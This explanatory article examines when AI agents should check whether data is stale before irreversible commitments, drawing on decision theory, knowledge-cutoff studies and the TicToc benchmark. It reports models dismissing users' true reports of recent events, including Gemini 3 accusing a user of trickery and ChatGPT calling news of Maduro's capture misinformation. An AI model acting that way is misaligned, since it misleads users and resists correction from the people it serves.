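# Should Agents Check Whether Their Data Is Stale Before Committing Resources?

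## What stale data is and when a check is worth its cost

Stale data was correct when it was recorded but no longer matches the world in a way that matters to a decision. Every agent, meaning any person, institution or program that chooses actions, relies on records made in the past, and their age is usually harmless. It does harm when the agent makes a commitment, which is an action that uses up resources and is hard or impossible to undo, such as paying a supplier or deleting a database. Since the mid-twentieth century, statisticians and economists have studied when it is worth learning more before acting. The question now also applies to AI agents, which are language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that act through tools such as web browsers, databases and payment systems.

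Suppose an AI agent buys parts for a plumbing wholesaler. At 8 a.m. it queries the stock database, which lists three pumps of a certain size in stock and none on order. At 6 p.m. it is about to buy forty more for $5,000. The pumps are custom-made and can't be returned, and a colleague may have ordered the same ones at noon. The agent can rely on the morning's figures or query the database again at a small cost. The second query would be a freshness check, which tests whether the data behind a commitment still holds before the agent makes that commitment.

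### What a fresh reading can cure

Another query would probably reveal the colleague's order. But other information about the purchase could also be out of date, and querying the database again would not help with all of it.

A language model's training data contains little or nothing from after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff. If the manufacturer discontinued the pump after that date, the agent may still order it from memory. The agent can avoid this by checking the current catalogue, but nothing in the model's memory marks the pump as discontinued, so the agent needs some other reason to check.

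The ten hours between the morning query and the evening order are a check-to-use gap, the time between verifying a fact and acting on it, during which the fact can change. A new query just before the order shortens the gap to seconds but cannot eliminate it while the query and the order are separate steps. A gap of this kind led to the Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025.

Rereading the data doesn't fix a data lag, the delay between an event and its appearance in the data. If the warehouse enters new orders overnight, the query at six returns the same three pumps as the query at eight. Rereading may even do harm, since the old error now carries a new timestamp. The agent needs to consult a different source (somebody who can ask the purchasing staff), wait until morning, or use a nowcast, which is an estimate of a current value whose official figure is not yet available.

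The order can also be a mistake when the stock figure is correct and current. The agent wants forty pumps because past sales imply that the firm will sell forty. If the region's largest builder has just closed, that inference fails. This is a regime change, a shift after which relationships learned from past data no longer hold. Machine-learning researchers use the term concept drift for changes over time in the relationship a model has learned. A single check of the stock can't reveal such a change. Somebody has to compare forecasts with outcomes, which takes time, or learn of the closure some other way.

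### The value of looking first

In 1966, Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, gave the standard account of when to look for more information. The value of information is how much an agent can expect its decision to improve if it learns a fact first. It equals the average payoff of the best action after each possible answer, weighted by the probability of that answer, minus the expected payoff of the best action available now.

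*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026), a study of planning for simulated robots, gives a small example. Two doors lead to a goal, each by a route of ten steps, and one of them, chosen at random, is locked. A wrong guess adds eight steps, so guessing takes fourteen on average. A switch shows which door is locked, and visiting it adds two steps. Knowing which door is locked saves four steps on average, so an agent that checks the switch first arrives in twelve. A planner that fixes its whole route in advance never visits the switch, because it would walk to the same door whatever the switch showed, and the visit would only add two steps.

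Hirshleifer (1971) made the general point in *The Private and Social Value of Information*: "Information is of value only if it can affect action." If the wholesaler has already signed the contract, or if the agent will buy the pumps whatever the database shows, a second query is worthless however old the first one is. In tests, AI agents sometimes spend resources on such checks.

When an observation is free, a lone decision maker who uses it well cannot lower their expected payoff by looking. They can always ignore the observation and do what they would have done anyway, which has the same expected payoff as never looking, so the best way to use it must do at least as well. Zhang (2026), in *Seen Is Set in Stone*, traces the result to Howard and to Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), a mathematical paper on ranking experiments by how informative they are.

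A language model may not use the result of a check well. *The Value of Memory in Language Agents* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the value of a record when used as well as possible from the value a particular system gets from it, which can be zero or negative. In the paper's worked example, a saved record makes it possible to cut the expected loss from 3/8 to 1/4. A program that falls back on a default plan whenever any part of the record is missing stays at 3/8, even though the record contains what it needs to do better.

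Most checks take at least a small fee and a few seconds, which the agent has to weigh against the value of the information. A few observations also change the situation. For example, a read receipt alerts the sender of a message, and a laboratory test can use up the only sample. Zhang tested whether five language models take such effects into account, using stories in which the agent may read records and then travel back in time once, under the rule that whatever it has read stays true. In one story, a dance troupe has probably left its golden dragon head behind, and the agent can go back and load it onto the van. If the agent first looks at a photograph taken after the van left, seven times in ten it sees the head still in the hall and can no longer load it, so the chance of success drops from 100% to 30%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the harmful record in 56% of episodes, GPT-6 Luna in 39% and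 DeepSeek Flash in 4%. When every record carried a one-sentence reminder that reading it can make some changes impossible, the rate fell to 1% for Sonnet and 6% for Luna.

Stock control is very different from time travel, and an ordinary database query removes no options. The experiment is relevant here mostly because it suggests that several current models treat reading as harmless unless something at the record itself prompts them to think about it.

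Free information can also hurt when several parties are involved, even if nobody misuses it. Hirshleifer's traders own claims to corn, some of which pay out in one possible future and some in another. If they trade before the outcome is known, each can insure against bad luck by swapping part of one claim for part of the other. If somebody announces the outcome first, the holders of the losing claims have nothing left to trade with. Risk-averse traders would therefore pay an informed outsider to keep quiet until they had traded. Hirshleifer adds that where people can still change what they produce, early news lets them move investment to more profitable uses, and that gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. The wholesaler's agent is in the simple case when it reads its own database, but it may not be if it telephones every supplier in the region to ask whether pumps are running short,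 since the calls could move the price.

### Irreversibility and the value of waiting

Learning more before committing is worth more when the commitment can't be undone. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked this out for the development of wild land. A government that preserves a forest this year can still clear it next year, but it can't reverse the decision once the forest is cleared. If the value of the standing forest is uncertain and research will soon reveal more about it, preservation has an extra benefit that a simple comparison of expected values leaves out. Economists call this benefit quasi-option value, and it doesn't depend on risk aversion.

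Suppose the agent is considering a $10,000 special order of pumps, with no returns, for a building project that the customer will confirm or cancel on Friday. The pumps will sell for $16,000 if the project goes ahead and $6,000 if it doesn't, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Ordering today has an expected profit of $1,000, so an agent that only checks whether the expected profit is positive will order. If the agent waits until Friday, it will pay an extra $500 for express delivery if the project goes ahead and buy nothing if it doesn't, for an expected profit of half of $5,500, or $2,750. But if the supplier accepts returns at full price, the agent can order today, return the pumps on Friday if the customer cancels, and expect a profit of $3,000, so it has no reason to wait.

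According to *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, waiting to learn more has value only when uncertainty, irreversibility and the chance to learn are all present. Delay gains nothing if it brings no new information. It can also do irreversible harm. The chapter's example is climate policy, where warming continues while governments wait for better science.

The size of the effect seems to vary a great deal in practice. The chapter reports a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than getting the ordinary valuations right. It also reports a survey of 158 people about water quality at Clear Lake, Iowa, which put the cost of giving up the chance to learn at more than 75% of what respondents would pay on average. Two estimates this far apart, one from a small survey, do not support a general figure, but they do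 suggest working out the value of waiting case by case.

### A rule for when to check

A freshness check is a very short wait, so the same reasoning applies, and for a single ageing record it reduces to a formula. Let changes to the record arrive at random at an average rate of *r* per hour. In a brief interval *dt* the chance that nothing changes is 1 − *r dt*. Multiplying that chance over all the brief intervals in *t* hours gives exp(−*rt*), so a record of age *t* has changed with probability 1 − exp(−*rt*). Many changes are harmless, such as a corrected shelf number, so let *m* be the share that matter. Let *L* be the loss if the agent commits on a record that has changed in a way that matters, *d* the chance that the check catches such a change, and *c* the cost of the check. The agent should check when

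(1 − exp(−*rt*)) × *m* × *d* × *L* > *c*

For the pump order, suppose the record changes once every fifty hours on average, so *r* is 0.02, and the agent's copy is ten hours old. The chance that the record has changed is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18%. If one change in five matters, the chance of a change that matters is 3.6%, and a check that catches 90% of such changes has a 3.3% chance of catching one. If a mistaken order wastes the whole $5,000, the check is worth about $163, far more than its $2 cost, so the agent should run it. If the supplier took returns for a $50 fee, the same check would be worth about $1.63, and the agent should skip it.

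Irreversibility affects the decision through the size of the loss, *L*. A returns policy cut the loss by a factor of a hundred and reversed the answer. The formula also gives the age at which a check breaks even for each order. If the loss is $5,000, the check pays for itself once the record is about seven minutes old. If the loss is $50, that takes twelve and a half hours. Below a loss of about $11 the check never pays for itself, because it can save only 18% of the loss even when the record has certainly changed. An expiry time that ignores the stakes, such as "query again after an hour", would be too lax for the $5,000 order and too strict for the $50 order.

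Data can go stale again after each check. If the agent queries the database at six and then spends an hour comparing suppliers, the expected loss from changes during that hour rises back to about $20 on the $5,000 order, ten times the price of another query.

The formula assumes that the agent would place the order without a check. Suppose a good order earns a profit of only $100. Ordering without checking then loses about $85 on average, so an agent that can't check should buy nothing. The check is still worth having because it lets the agent place good orders it would otherwise skip, but its value falls to about $78. False alarms reduce the value further. If the check wrongly stops one good order in twenty and a good order earns $1,000, false alarms cost about $48 per check on average.

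### When nobody knows the rate of change

These corrections are manageable. The rule's weak point is the rate *r*, which the example takes as given. The table shows the effect of making *r* ten times lower or higher, with the record still ten hours old and the other figures unchanged.

| Changes per hour | Chance of a change in ten hours | Value of the check, $50 loss | Value of the check, $5,000 loss |
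|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 2% | $0.18 | $18 |
| 0.02 | 18% | $1.63 | $163 |
| 0.2 | 86% | $7.78 | $778 |

For the $5,000 order, a $2 check is worth running in every row, so the error doesn't change the decision. For the $50 order, the agent should check only in the last row. The agent therefore needs a good estimate of the rate mainly when the potential loss is modest or the check is expensive.

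An agent can try to estimate the rate from the record's history, but a period without changes doesn't prove that the rate is low. Suppose the agent has watched the pump record for fifty hours and seen no change. If the true rate were 0.06 per hour, this would still happen about 5% of the time, so the agent cannot confidently rule that rate out. At that rate, the check on the $50 order is worth about $4, twice its cost.

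The formula also ignores the fact that changes tend to come in clusters. The shortage that prompts the agent to buy pumps prompts its colleagues to buy them too, so the record is most likely to change just when the agent is about to rely on it. A rate averaged over a calm year will be too low on such a day. A lasting change in conditions can also shift the underlying rate, and then even a long history is a poor guide.

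### Judging whether the evidence is ready

Several 2026 papers apply this kind of reasoning to language-model agents. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) makes the broadest proposal, that an agent should judge whether its evidence is ready for the decision before answering or acting. It borrows the term "epistemic action" from the cognitive scientists David Kirsh and Paul Maglio, who in 1994 distinguished actions that uncover information, or make it easier to use, from actions that directly advance a task. For example, turning a whole Rubik's Cube to see its hidden side is an epistemic action, whereas turning one face is a move in the puzzle.

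Liu and colleagues describe three modes, in which an agent acquires evidence it lacks, transforms evidence whose form hides what matters, or probes a system to produce a response that no existing record contains. A freshness check is a form of acquisition. The agent chooses among the available actions using Howard's rule, taking the one with the highest expected value for the later decision after subtracting its cost. Committing now is always an option, with a cost of zero.

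The paper's own contribution concerns which other options the agent has. An agent given only a search tool cannot choose an experiment, even with a perfect estimate of what the experiment would be worth. Data lag is an example. If an agent's only tool is the stock database, it will not find an order that nobody has entered, however often it rereads the data. The paper argues this point without reporting any experiments, but the point hardly needs them.

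In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) built and tested such a rule for questions that an agent asks its user. The language model assigns probabilities to what the user might want, simulates the possible answers to a candidate question, and estimates how much each answer would improve its final choice. It asks only if the expected improvement exceeds a set cost per question. In guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendation and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. This is good evidence that language models can estimate the value of information well enough to act on it, but weaker evidence about stale data, because the users' wishes stay fixed while the agent asks about them, so the method needs no estimate of *r*.

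Lin and colleagues' work is closer to the problem of facts that go out of date. They distinguish rereading an archive, which recovers what was once known, from checking a live source, which can add new information. In their example, a release plan depends on an audit receipt that a later notice invalidates. Following the saved plan unchanged gives an expected loss of 1/4. Updating only the receipt reduces the loss to zero, while resetting the whole plan repeats finished work half the time and gives a loss of 1/8. So when the wholesaler's agent finds a change, it should correct the affected facts, since starting over is often wasteful.

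An agent may be able to check its evidence but not realise that it needs to, and Liu and colleagues propose a test for this. Testers would give the agent the same task twice, once explicitly giving it the evidence-gathering step and once making that step available without mentioning when to use it. The difference between the two scores would show how often the agent fails to recognise that its evidence is inadequate.

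## Knowledge cutoffs: do language models know what year it is?

On November 17, 2025, a day before Google released its language model Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025, but the model would not accept this. Karpathy wrote on X that it "kept inventing reasons why I must be trying to trick it". Its search tool was off, so it had only its training data and his messages to go by. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that once Karpathy turned search on, the model found the date and wrote that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock". According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), other users replied with similar stories, including attempts to convince models of who a country's leader was.

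A model that assumes the present is the last year in its training data has no reason to check whether its memory is out of date, and Gemini 3 dismissed the user who gave it a reason. Search did not fully fix the problem. In early 2026, some users who read the model's written reasoning found that it still treated current news as satire or a test scenario, though its final answers were usually right.

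### A denial in January 2026

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later, WIRED asked several chatbots why, as reported in *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* (2026). ChatGPT denied that the capture had happened. It blamed the user's confusion on "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", as quoted by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news* (2026). The AI search service Perplexity also denied the capture, while Google's chatbot answered correctly. Claude first said that no such thing had happened as of its knowledge cutoff in January 2025, then searched the web and summarised ten news sources.

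Claude checked for freshness by dating what it had in memory, acknowledging that things might have changed since, and searching. ChatGPT could have done the same. The version WIRED used had a September 2024 cutoff, so it could not have known of the capture from its training data, but it had a search tool. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web* (2026), an article from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, reports that when the center asked ChatGPT the same question two days later, it searched and answered correctly. Since OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, the article attributes the difference to inconsistent decisions about when to search.

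That explanation is plausible, though it rests on one question asked on two days, and by January 5 there was far more news to find. Perplexity's account supports it. A spokesperson told WIRED that the company's system had flagged the question as likely fraud, so it used less computing power to answer it. CJR explains that chatbot companies don't search the web for every query because searching is slow and expensive. Automated systems decide which queries justify the cost, and the companies don't disclose how. In effect, these systems estimate the value of information, and two of them badly misjudged it on January 3.

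### The year in the grammar and the year in the answer

A model's idea of the date could come from the text it was trained on, from answers its developer taught it to give, or from its instructions. The most detailed attempt to separate these is a Stanford University study from August 2026, by van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*

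Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. In post-training, developers train it further on examples of requests and good responses, so that it answers questions and follows instructions. The study uses two measures of the year a model treats as current, and each depends mainly on a different training stage.

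One measure uses verb tense to estimate which year a model treats as the present. The researchers gave a model openings such as "In 1960 there", one for each year from 1950 to 2050, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible next word. They counted "was" and "were" as past tense, and "is", "are" and "will" as present or future. The model's implied year is the first year for which the present and future words are together more likely than the past ones. For example, if a model tends to continue "In 2022 there" with "was" and "In 2023 there" with "will", its implied year is 2023.

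Across 13 base models, the implied year differed from the year the training data ended by an average of 0.85 years. It was exactly right for four models, one or two years early for eight, and a year late for one. All 13 were fairly small, with training data ending between 2020 and 2023. For the two models whose training the researchers followed most closely, the implied year moved forward by two years when pre-training switched to a newer collection of text, and it closely tracked how often each year appeared with each tense in that text.

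The other measure is the stated year, which is the year the model gives when asked. The researchers used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and averaged the answers. For the base version of OLMo2-1B, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the average was 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After post-training on instructions, the model answered 2023 every time.

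To find out where that answer came from, the researchers repeated the post-training with every year in the examples shifted by a fixed amount. When they shifted the years forward by 200, the model answered 2223. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, it consistently answered 2021. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to make the answers consistent, but the years in the examples determined which year the model gave. A confident answer about the date may reflect only when someone compiled those examples.

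The two measures also seem to rely on different internal processes. In a larger OLMo2 model, the researchers found that a small component of the internal activity at the year's position in the sentence controlled the tense. When they replaced that component's value with the one from another year, the verb changed to match. They found no comparable component for the stated year, and the parts that affected that answer varied with the wording of the question.

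### Trying to change the year

Developers can't retrain a model every January, so van Adrichem and colleagues tested three alternatives to full retraining for updating OLMo2-1B. They put a new year in the system prompt, the standing instruction that a developer places ahead of the user's messages. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on examples with shifted years. They also edited the model's weights, the numbers set during training, to change either year directly.

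| Method | Stated year | Implied year |
|---|---|---|
| Year in the system prompt | Correct for 94.6% of 351 target years | Correct for 1.7% |
| Fine-tuning on shifted years | Within one year for all 8 targets | Correct for 1 of 8 |
| Weight edit aimed at the stated year | Correct for all 8 targets | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Weight edit aimed at the implied year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years for all 8 targets |

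No method moved both years reliably. The prompting result also depended on first fine-tuning the model with a year in its system prompt. A version without that training stated the correct year only 50.7% of the time.

The 1.7% figure probably understates how well prompting works for realistic dates, since a model in use today needs to move forward by only a year or two. The targets ran from 1900 to 2250, but the implied year always stayed between 2019 and 2030. The roughly six correct results must therefore have come from the twelve targets in that range, a success rate of about half.

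Results for other models varied widely when the target year was in the system prompt. Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, always stated the right year, and its implied year matched for 53.3% of targets. Two smaller Qwen models also always stated the right year, but their implied years matched for about 1% of targets or fewer. The largest Gemma 3 model, from Google, stated the right year for only 29.6% of targets. Model size predicted neither result well.

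None of these experiments had a model use a tool, spend money or decide whether to check anything. Nobody has shown that the implied year affects what an agent does, and it may affect only the model's grammar. The study did not include Gemini 3, so a conflict between an implied year of 2024 and a stated year of 2025 is only a possible explanation for that model's denials. Researchers could test whether the implied year affects behavior by editing an agent's weights to move that year back by a few years, leaving its stated year unchanged, and counting how often it searches before acting.

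### Why a published cutoff is a poor guide

An agent that has the right date still needs to work out how old its information is. Most developers publish a knowledge cutoff, but subtracting it from today's date often underestimates that age, because a model's knowledge of a subject can be years older than its newest training data.

*Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "effective cutoff" for the date of the version of a source, such as Wikipedia, that a model matches most closely. To find it, the researchers collected 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles as they stood in each month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured how well a model predicted each version and took the month with the best predictions. The training data for RedPajama, an open model, included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model best matched the versions from 2019.

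Cheng and colleagues traced the gap to two causes. Developers take much of their training text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and a collection it gathered in 2023 contains many old copies of Wikipedia articles, some from 2016. Developers' software for removing duplicates also often misses copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in RedPajama's training data came from before 2023.

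Removing duplicates can even make a model's knowledge older. Some earlier models best matched their newest copy of Wikipedia, from March 2020, because their developers had deliberately included it three times. A version of one of these models trained without the repeated copies best matched an earlier date.

Van Adrichem and colleagues also tried this method on their 13 models. It missed the end date of the training data by 2.71 years on average, which they count against it. But the method estimates the age of the text a model has learned best, so a large gap may be a correct finding. RedPajama's training data ends in 2023, while the verb tenses suggest 2021 and the Wikipedia text suggests 2019. Of these dates, 2019 is probably the most useful for judging how old the model's answer about a frequently edited subject will be.

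The Stanford researchers found a similar lag when they asked two OLMo2 models about 18 recurring facts, such as the host of the most recent Summer Olympics. The base models gave the answer that was correct at the end of their training data for only 4% of prompts, and an answer that had been correct earlier for 81%. After post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the time and gave the up-to-date answer 25% of the time. This suggests that if the wholesaler's agent relies on a language model's memory to name a manufacturer's latest pump, it may get one that was already outdated at the model's cutoff.

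Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025), in *LLMLagBench*, tested more recent models, including commercial ones whose internal probabilities outsiders can't inspect. They wrote 1,713 questions about unpredictable events, about seven for each week from 2021 to 2025. A typical question asks for the date a well-known person died. They scored each model's answers, ordered the scores by event date, and used a statistical method to find where the average dropped. They also recorded how often each model declined to answer and what it gave as its own cutoff.

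| Model | Cutoff given by the developer | Cutoff given by the model | Measured drops | Declined to answer after the last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 | 32% |
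| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

A model's own estimate of its knowledge cutoff is evidently unreliable. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, gave a cutoff two years earlier than the one the test measured. It still attempted about two thirds of the questions about events after its measured cutoff, even though an early estimate should encourage checking and the test instructed every model to reply "I don't know" instead of speculating. It scored very low on those questions. An agent built on such a model would get little warning that a question was beyond the model's knowledge.

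Claude Sonnet 4's scores fell in two steps. On a scale from 0 to 2, it averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events between then and December 2024, and 0.05 for later events. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that Anthropic, its developer, first trained it on data up to early 2023 and later added a smaller amount of newer material. That may be right, but in the same results, models from eight other companies also show a drop in the second half of February 2023, and nine developers are unlikely to have stopped collecting data within the same two weeks. A change in the difficulty of the questions, or in web data that all the companies use, seems at least as likely. The finding that knowledge declines before the published cutoff probably holds either way.

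A model may also know about events after its published cutoff. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, whose published cutoff was October 2023, when President Biden had met Xi Jinping in 2023. The model replied that it had no record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly dated the meeting to November 15. The model may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. But developers sometimes publish a cutoff that covers only pre-training, and their post-training data can be newer.

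Many tasks depend on recent facts but don't mention time, so even an accurate cutoff date may not prompt a model to check whether its information is current. Pęzik and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3.1 whether a certain level of lead in factory workers' blood called for intervention. Its answer relied on older, less protective US standards. The answer did not mention that the European Union had set its limit at exactly that level in February 2024, or that the model's information might be out of date.

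### Dates and search instructions

The simplest remedy is to put the current date in the system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's website and mobile apps supply the date at the start of every conversation, but that updates to these prompts do not apply to the API, which other companies use to build agents. A firm building its own purchasing agent must therefore supply the date itself or give the agent a tool that returns it.

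Google's *Prompt design strategies* suggests telling Gemini 3 Flash to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries, and also telling it that its knowledge cutoff is January 2025. Given both dates, a model can work out how much it may have missed without relying on its own estimate of when its training ended. But the suggested wording includes the sentence "Remember it is 2025 this year", which has been out of date since January 1, 2026, so any prompt that still contains it gives the model the wrong year. It is safer to have software insert the current date at the start of each session.

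A date at the top of a long conversation also becomes outdated, so some developers timestamp messages or add reminders of elapsed time. The date doesn't show which stored memories have since become false.

Developers can also tell a model about particular events. According to the programmer Simon Willison, Claude 4.6 would deny that Donald Trump was president unless its system prompt included a sentence stating that he was. Anthropic dropped the sentence for Claude 4.7, which has a cutoff of January 2026. Anthropic's published prompt for the later Claude Opus 5 contains a notice about a suspension connected with export controls, with the explanation that these events came after the model's training data and that Claude "doesn't deny the suspension happened". Willison attributes the notice to a wish to prevent wrong answers on the subject, so Anthropic apparently still saw a risk of denials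 in August 2026. Each such notice covers only one fact, and developers can add it only after somebody has noticed the need. The Opus 5 wording allows for the notice itself going out of date by adding that Claude "checks for newer information when it can search".

A more general remedy is to tell the model to search according to how quickly a fact changes. This is the rule from the previous section, with the time since the cutoff as the age of the record. The version of ChatGPT that denied Maduro's capture answered about sixteen months after its cutoff. If a fact changes once a year on average, the chance that it has changed in that time is 1 − exp(−16/12), or 74%, so the model should nearly always search. It should always search for prices and stock levels, which change much faster, and never for the boiling point of water. For something that changes once in ten years, such as the leadership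 of a country with a long-serving president, the chance is only 12%.

A rule based only on how often a fact changes might therefore skip the search in the case where ChatGPT failed. But the user's mention of Maduro's capture was itself evidence that something had changed. A good instruction would tell the model to search whenever a user mentions something that conflicts with its memory, however stable the fact normally is.

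Models may disregard that kind of evidence. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that when a prompt contradicts real-world facts, the model may fall back on its training data. The guide's example is a prompt claiming that crabs are fictional, which a model is right to resist to some extent. But a true report of a surprising recent event can look much like a false claim to a model relying on training data alone, and the model can only tell them apart by searching. For work that depends on supplied documents, Google recommends stating that they are the only source of truth for the session.

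It is hard to tell how well current models follow search instructions. Willison points out that the prompts Anthropic publishes omit the tool descriptions, where a developer would usually explain when to search. Anthropic also notes that, for current models, it publishes only one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. For dates, tests by van Adrichem and colleagues give rates from 23% to 100% for the Gemma and Qwen models. For search, the evidence from 2026 is mostly individual conversations, like those about Maduro, with models that their developers have since replaced. A firm about to spend $5,000 on pumps it can't return can have its software query the manufacturer's catalogue before every order rather than rely on the model's judgement, so the check happens even if the model has the wrong year.

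## Elapsed time: the TicToc test of when agents look again

Even if a firm's software checks the catalogue before every order, its purchasing agent must still judge the age of everything else it has read. Suppose the agent looks up a delivery slot for a customer, who asks later in the conversation how that slot compares with another. After a minute, the agent can answer from the earlier result, but after a day it should look again. A language model can't tell these cases apart unless something in its input gives the time. As *Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (2026) puts it, the model "observes tokens, not elapsed time", where tokens are the words and word fragments it processes.

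*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2026) calls the resulting failure "temporal blindness". It can cause under-checking, in which an agent reuses a reading it should have refreshed, or over-checking, in which it repeats a call for information that has almost certainly not changed. The paper's test, TicToc, measures both and expands a smaller version from *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025).

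### Conversations with a gap

TicToc has 76 scenarios, each a service with its own tools. It sorts them by how fast their information changes and uses three time gaps for each speed.

| Speed of change | Examples | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow (29 scenarios) | Tax rules, baggage limits | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Medium (25 scenarios) | Hotel rooms, parcel tracking | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
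| Fast (22 scenarios) | Share prices, patients' vital signs | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

The gaps in the table are averages. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the conversations from examples the researchers wrote by hand. In each one, the agent uses a tool, and the user later asks something that the earlier result would answer if it still held. For example, the user may repeat a question, compare two results or retry a booking that failed. A second model and then human reviewers removed conversations that gave the answer away with phrases such as "try again now", or that lacked the information needed to reply. The researchers made three copies of each of the remaining 1,864 conversations, differing only in the gap before the last question, for a total of 5,592 samples.

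Students and paid crowd workers then voted on whether the agent should answer directly or call a tool, and could mark their choice as only a leaning. Each sample received at least five votes. The researchers discarded surveys from people who repeatedly asked for a new call after a short gap but not after a longer one. A summary on a co-author's website, *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026), reports that 3,016 samples remained after unclear votes were removed. Voters wanted the agent to look again in 1,112 of them and to answer directly in 1,904.

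A model's score is its normalized alignment rate, the average of two hit rates: the share of look-again samples in which it calls a tool and the share of answer-directly samples in which it doesn't. For example, a model that calls a tool in 70% of the look-again samples and 40% of the answer-directly samples has hit rates of 70% and 60%, so it scores 65%. A model that never calls a tool agrees with the voters on 63% of all samples, because most of them are answer-directly cases. But its hit rates are 0% and 100%, so it scores 50%, the expected score for random guessing.

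The score always equals 50% plus half the difference between the two calling rates, so a model can raise it only by distinguishing the two kinds of case, not by calling tools more often in both.

### What timestamps changed

Cheng and colleagues tested 18 models, including OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and open models from the Qwen, Llama and Ministral families. Without timestamps, the models had no information about how much time had passed, and the best scored just above 55%. With a timestamp on every message, OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. This means that even the best model called tools at most 30 percentage points more often when voters wanted a fresh look than when they didn't.

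Without timestamps, Ministral-8B and Llama-3.2-3B called a tool in nearly every sample, while the OpenAI and Qwen models usually didn't. Adding timestamps made most models call tools more often in both kinds of case, so the timestamps seem to have acted as a general prompt to check.

Trouble subtracting dates doesn't explain the low scores. When the researchers stated the elapsed time outright, as in "2 minutes passed", most models did no better than with timestamps, and the few that improved gained at most four points. The models may not have used the information at all. Some Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before they answer, and only 1% to 3% of those passages mentioned timestamps, while 9% to 16% contained words connected with time.

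Models also called tools more often as conversations grew longer, with or without timestamps, even when the conversations compared had similar gaps. The researchers suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough sign of age. That would mislead an agent in both directions, since twenty quick messages may take five minutes and a two-message conversation can resume after a month.

Some of the smaller models reached a decision and then did the opposite. In a quarter of samples, Qwen3-1.7B decided in its reasoning to answer directly but called a tool anyway. These reversals accounted for 61% of its needless calls. They occurred in only about 2% of samples from the three largest Qwen3 models, so larger models' errors mostly have some other cause.

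### Reminders, rules and training

The researchers first added a reminder to the system prompt that the environment might change and that the model should be aware of elapsed time. The reminder had little or no effect.

A longer prompt gave rules with worked examples. In one, a garden assistant that has measured wet soil doesn't need to measure again after five minutes, because the soil can't have dried out, but should after four days. This prompt substantially improved the scores of o3 and o4-mini but did little for most other models. The examples relate elapsed time to the speed of change, a connection models had to work out themselves when given the short reminder. The stronger reasoning models could apparently apply that connection to new services.

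Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely. The preferred response was the one the voters had chosen, and samples with clearer votes had more influence. The researchers trained five open models, each with at most 8 billion weights, on 50 scenarios and tested them on the other 26. Cheng and colleagues call the gains "massive" but show them only in a chart, without stating the scores.

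Because the test scenarios were new, the models can't merely have memorised the answer for each service. They could still have learned a shortcut, because the gaps in the test scenarios came from the same distributions as in training. Three-second gaps appear only with fast-changing services, where they count as short, and three-month gaps appear only with slow-changing ones, where they are the longest. A model that learned to call a tool after roughly an hour, whatever the subject, might do quite well. A better test of the training would use gaps that make this shortcut fail, such as three months for the list of United Nations members and ten minutes for a share price.

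### Whether the voters were right

The scores measure agreement with people's preferences, which can differ from the best decision. Voters were instructed to consider how much time had passed and how quickly the information changes. The instructions didn't mention how serious a mistake would be, which matters just as much under the rule for when to check. The fast-changing scenarios include both a hospital patient's vital signs and the wait for a restaurant table, and an error on either counts the same.

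The scoring also gives equal weight to under-checking and over-checking. Suppose an agent faces 100 cases that need a check and 100 that don't, and that a needless check costs $2 while a missed one costs $100 on average. An agent that always checks scores 50% and wastes $200. The agent from the earlier example, which scores 65%, misses 30 checks and makes 40 needless ones, at a total cost of $3,080. So a model that scores no better than chance on TicToc could be the better buyer for expensive orders.

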